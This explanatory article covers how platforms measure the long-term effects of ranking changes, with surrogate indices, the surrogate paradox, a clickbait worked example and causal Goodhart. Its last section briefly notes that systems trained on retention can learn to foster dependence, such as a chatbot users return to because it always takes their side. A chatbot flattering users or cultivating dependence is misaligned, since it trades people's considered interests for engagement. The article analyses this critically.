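In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content using predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention (whether people keep using the product), but that some of their other predicted answers did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention.

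The evidence is better for quality ratings, which score an item the same way for every viewer. Facebook removed several of these ratings from ranking for a random group of users, the most important of which penalized clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month the group was more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

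*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, describes similar reversals. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, people spent less time on it at first but more after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their queries, then came back less often.

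Retention is easier to improve than satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little to detect. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. But these experiments compare individuals on the same platform, so they miss harm that reaches everyone, such as publishers changing what they write to rank higher.

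### Predicting outcomes that come too late

Most A/B tests end within a few weeks, long before a firm could measure the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to weigh after its trouble with GPT-4o. Google studied this problem with advertising, in experiments that Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang published in 2015. They measured how people learn to ignore adverts, or to notice them again, as Google changes how many it shows. As Sigerson and colleagues recount, the effects grew quickly and then levelled off, roughly following an exponential curve:

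$$\text{effect after time }t = L\,\big(1-e^{-t/k}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the final effect and $k$ sets how slowly people adapt. If $k$ were eight weeks, a two-week test would show only 22% of the final effect. On mobile phones, the effects were still growing after many weeks. In a later experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

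A firm that can't wait may use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them. The firm first takes old data in which it knows both the short-term measures $S$ and the long-term outcome $Y$, along with earlier characteristics $X$ such as a user's age. From these it learns to predict the outcome:

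$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. In a new randomised experiment, where $D$ is 1 for users who get the new version and 0 for the rest, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\tau=E[\mu(S,X)\mid D=1]-E[\mu(S,X)\mid D=0]$$

The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that among users with the same short-term measures and characteristics, the version they got must not help predict their long-term outcome. The old data must also be comparable, meaning that the same measures predict the same outcome in the new experiment. A firm with only the old data and the short experiment can't test these assumptions.

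Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. Measures from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. They also describe how clickbait could make the method fail. If people who clicked on past, informative adverts often bought the product, a clickbait advert that raises clicks would appear to raise sales too. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate should reduce the error.

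### When the surrogate points the wrong way

A change can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome, even though people with higher values of the surrogate do better. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials found that it increased deaths.

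The same can happen with a news site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of readers are frequent clickers and the rest are occasional ones. In the old data, 80% of frequent clickers and 50% of occasional ones still use the site six months later, or 62% of all readers. A new ranker promotes clickbait, and the share of frequent clickers rises to 50%. The surrogate index predicts that retention will rise to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

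But the new ranker disappoints readers more often, which lowers retention by 5 percentage points in both groups, to 75% and 45%. Overall retention is 60%, a drop of 2 points, whereas the index predicted a gain of 3. Frequent clickers still stay more often than occasional ones, so the correlation that justified the surrogate looks just as strong as before. Surrogacy fails because, among people who click equally often, those with the new ranker are more likely to leave.

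Confounding can also cause the paradox. People with more free time may click more and be more likely to stay, so getting someone to click more may not make them stay. Meta's finding that hearts predicted which new users would return has this weakness. The paradox can also arise when a change raises the surrogate for one group, but the surrogate affects the outcome only for another group.

Reversals seem to be uncommon in practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Most of the experts at the workshop considered reversals rare, but changes to content quality were one of the main exceptions, so clickbait is one of the worst cases in which to trust short-term results.

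### Learning surrogates from past experiments

If differences between users confound the relation between clicks and retention, a firm can check whether changes that raised clicks in past experiments also raised retention. Most experts at the workshop preferred this method, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to use it.

Chance can also create a false relation. If an experiment's treatment group happens to contain more keen users, both its clicks and its retention will look better than they should. Let $\hat P$ and $\hat Y$ be the estimated effects on the short-term and long-term measures, each equal to the true effect, $P$ or $Y$, plus an error. Across experiments,

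$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat P,\hat Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(P,Y)+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_P,\varepsilon_Y)$$

The last term can be large even if none of the changes had any effect. One solution is to split each experiment's users randomly in half and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the last term disappears.

Sometimes a firm can measure the outcome it cares about within the experiment, but with too much noise to detect small effects. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, shows how Netflix can then combine it with a more sensitive proxy:

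$$\hat Z=a\hat P+(1-a)\hat Y$$

The weight $a$ depends on how closely the two effects were correlated in past experiments and on the size of the new experiment. With the values from Chou's simulation, the proxy's weight is about 93% when each group has 1,000 users and about 11% when each has 20,000. With unlimited users, it would fall to zero. Even at 11%, the proxy matters, because the true effects on it are typically ten times as large.

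Even a surrogate learned from experiments can fail once teams start trying to raise it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a team that finds in past experiments that changes which raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. The team might then raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, which would break the relation. Learning the relation from randomised tests does not prevent this problem, called causal Goodhart, because none of those tests included the notifications. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments to check any surrogate.

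There is less evidence about training a system to raise a surrogate than about using a surrogate to judge the system. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers trained a policy on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue. It performed similarly to a policy trained on the actual long-term outcome, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had low statistical power. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

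### Does coming back mean that people are better off?

Training models to raise retention can teach them to encourage dependence. People may return to a feed out of habit, or to a chatbot because it always takes their side, and then say they wish they used it less.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stay in a session on impulse but decide more thoughtfully whether to start one. If a platform wastes too much of their time, they eventually stop visiting, so retention should reflect their considered wishes better than watch time does. The long-run results from Facebook and YouTube fit this, since clickbait and trashy videos raised activity at first but lowered it later.

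But even in the model, retention shows only whether the benefit is above zero. In the example with $v=1.5$ and $w=1$, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.7 cuts the value of a session from 2.5 to 0.17, yet the user keeps coming. People with little else to do would tolerate more unwanted items. If $w$ were 0.5, the user would keep coming until sessions averaged ten of them, compared with 2.5 when $w$ is 1.

The model also leaves out how habits form. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in models of addiction, past use changes how much people enjoy something later and how they feel without it. If using a product makes life without it worse, returning each day can be the thoughtful choice even though the person would have been better off never starting.

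Experiments that get people to stop using social media can show how users would feel without it, which retention data don't record. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two such experiments in which people who stopped did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.
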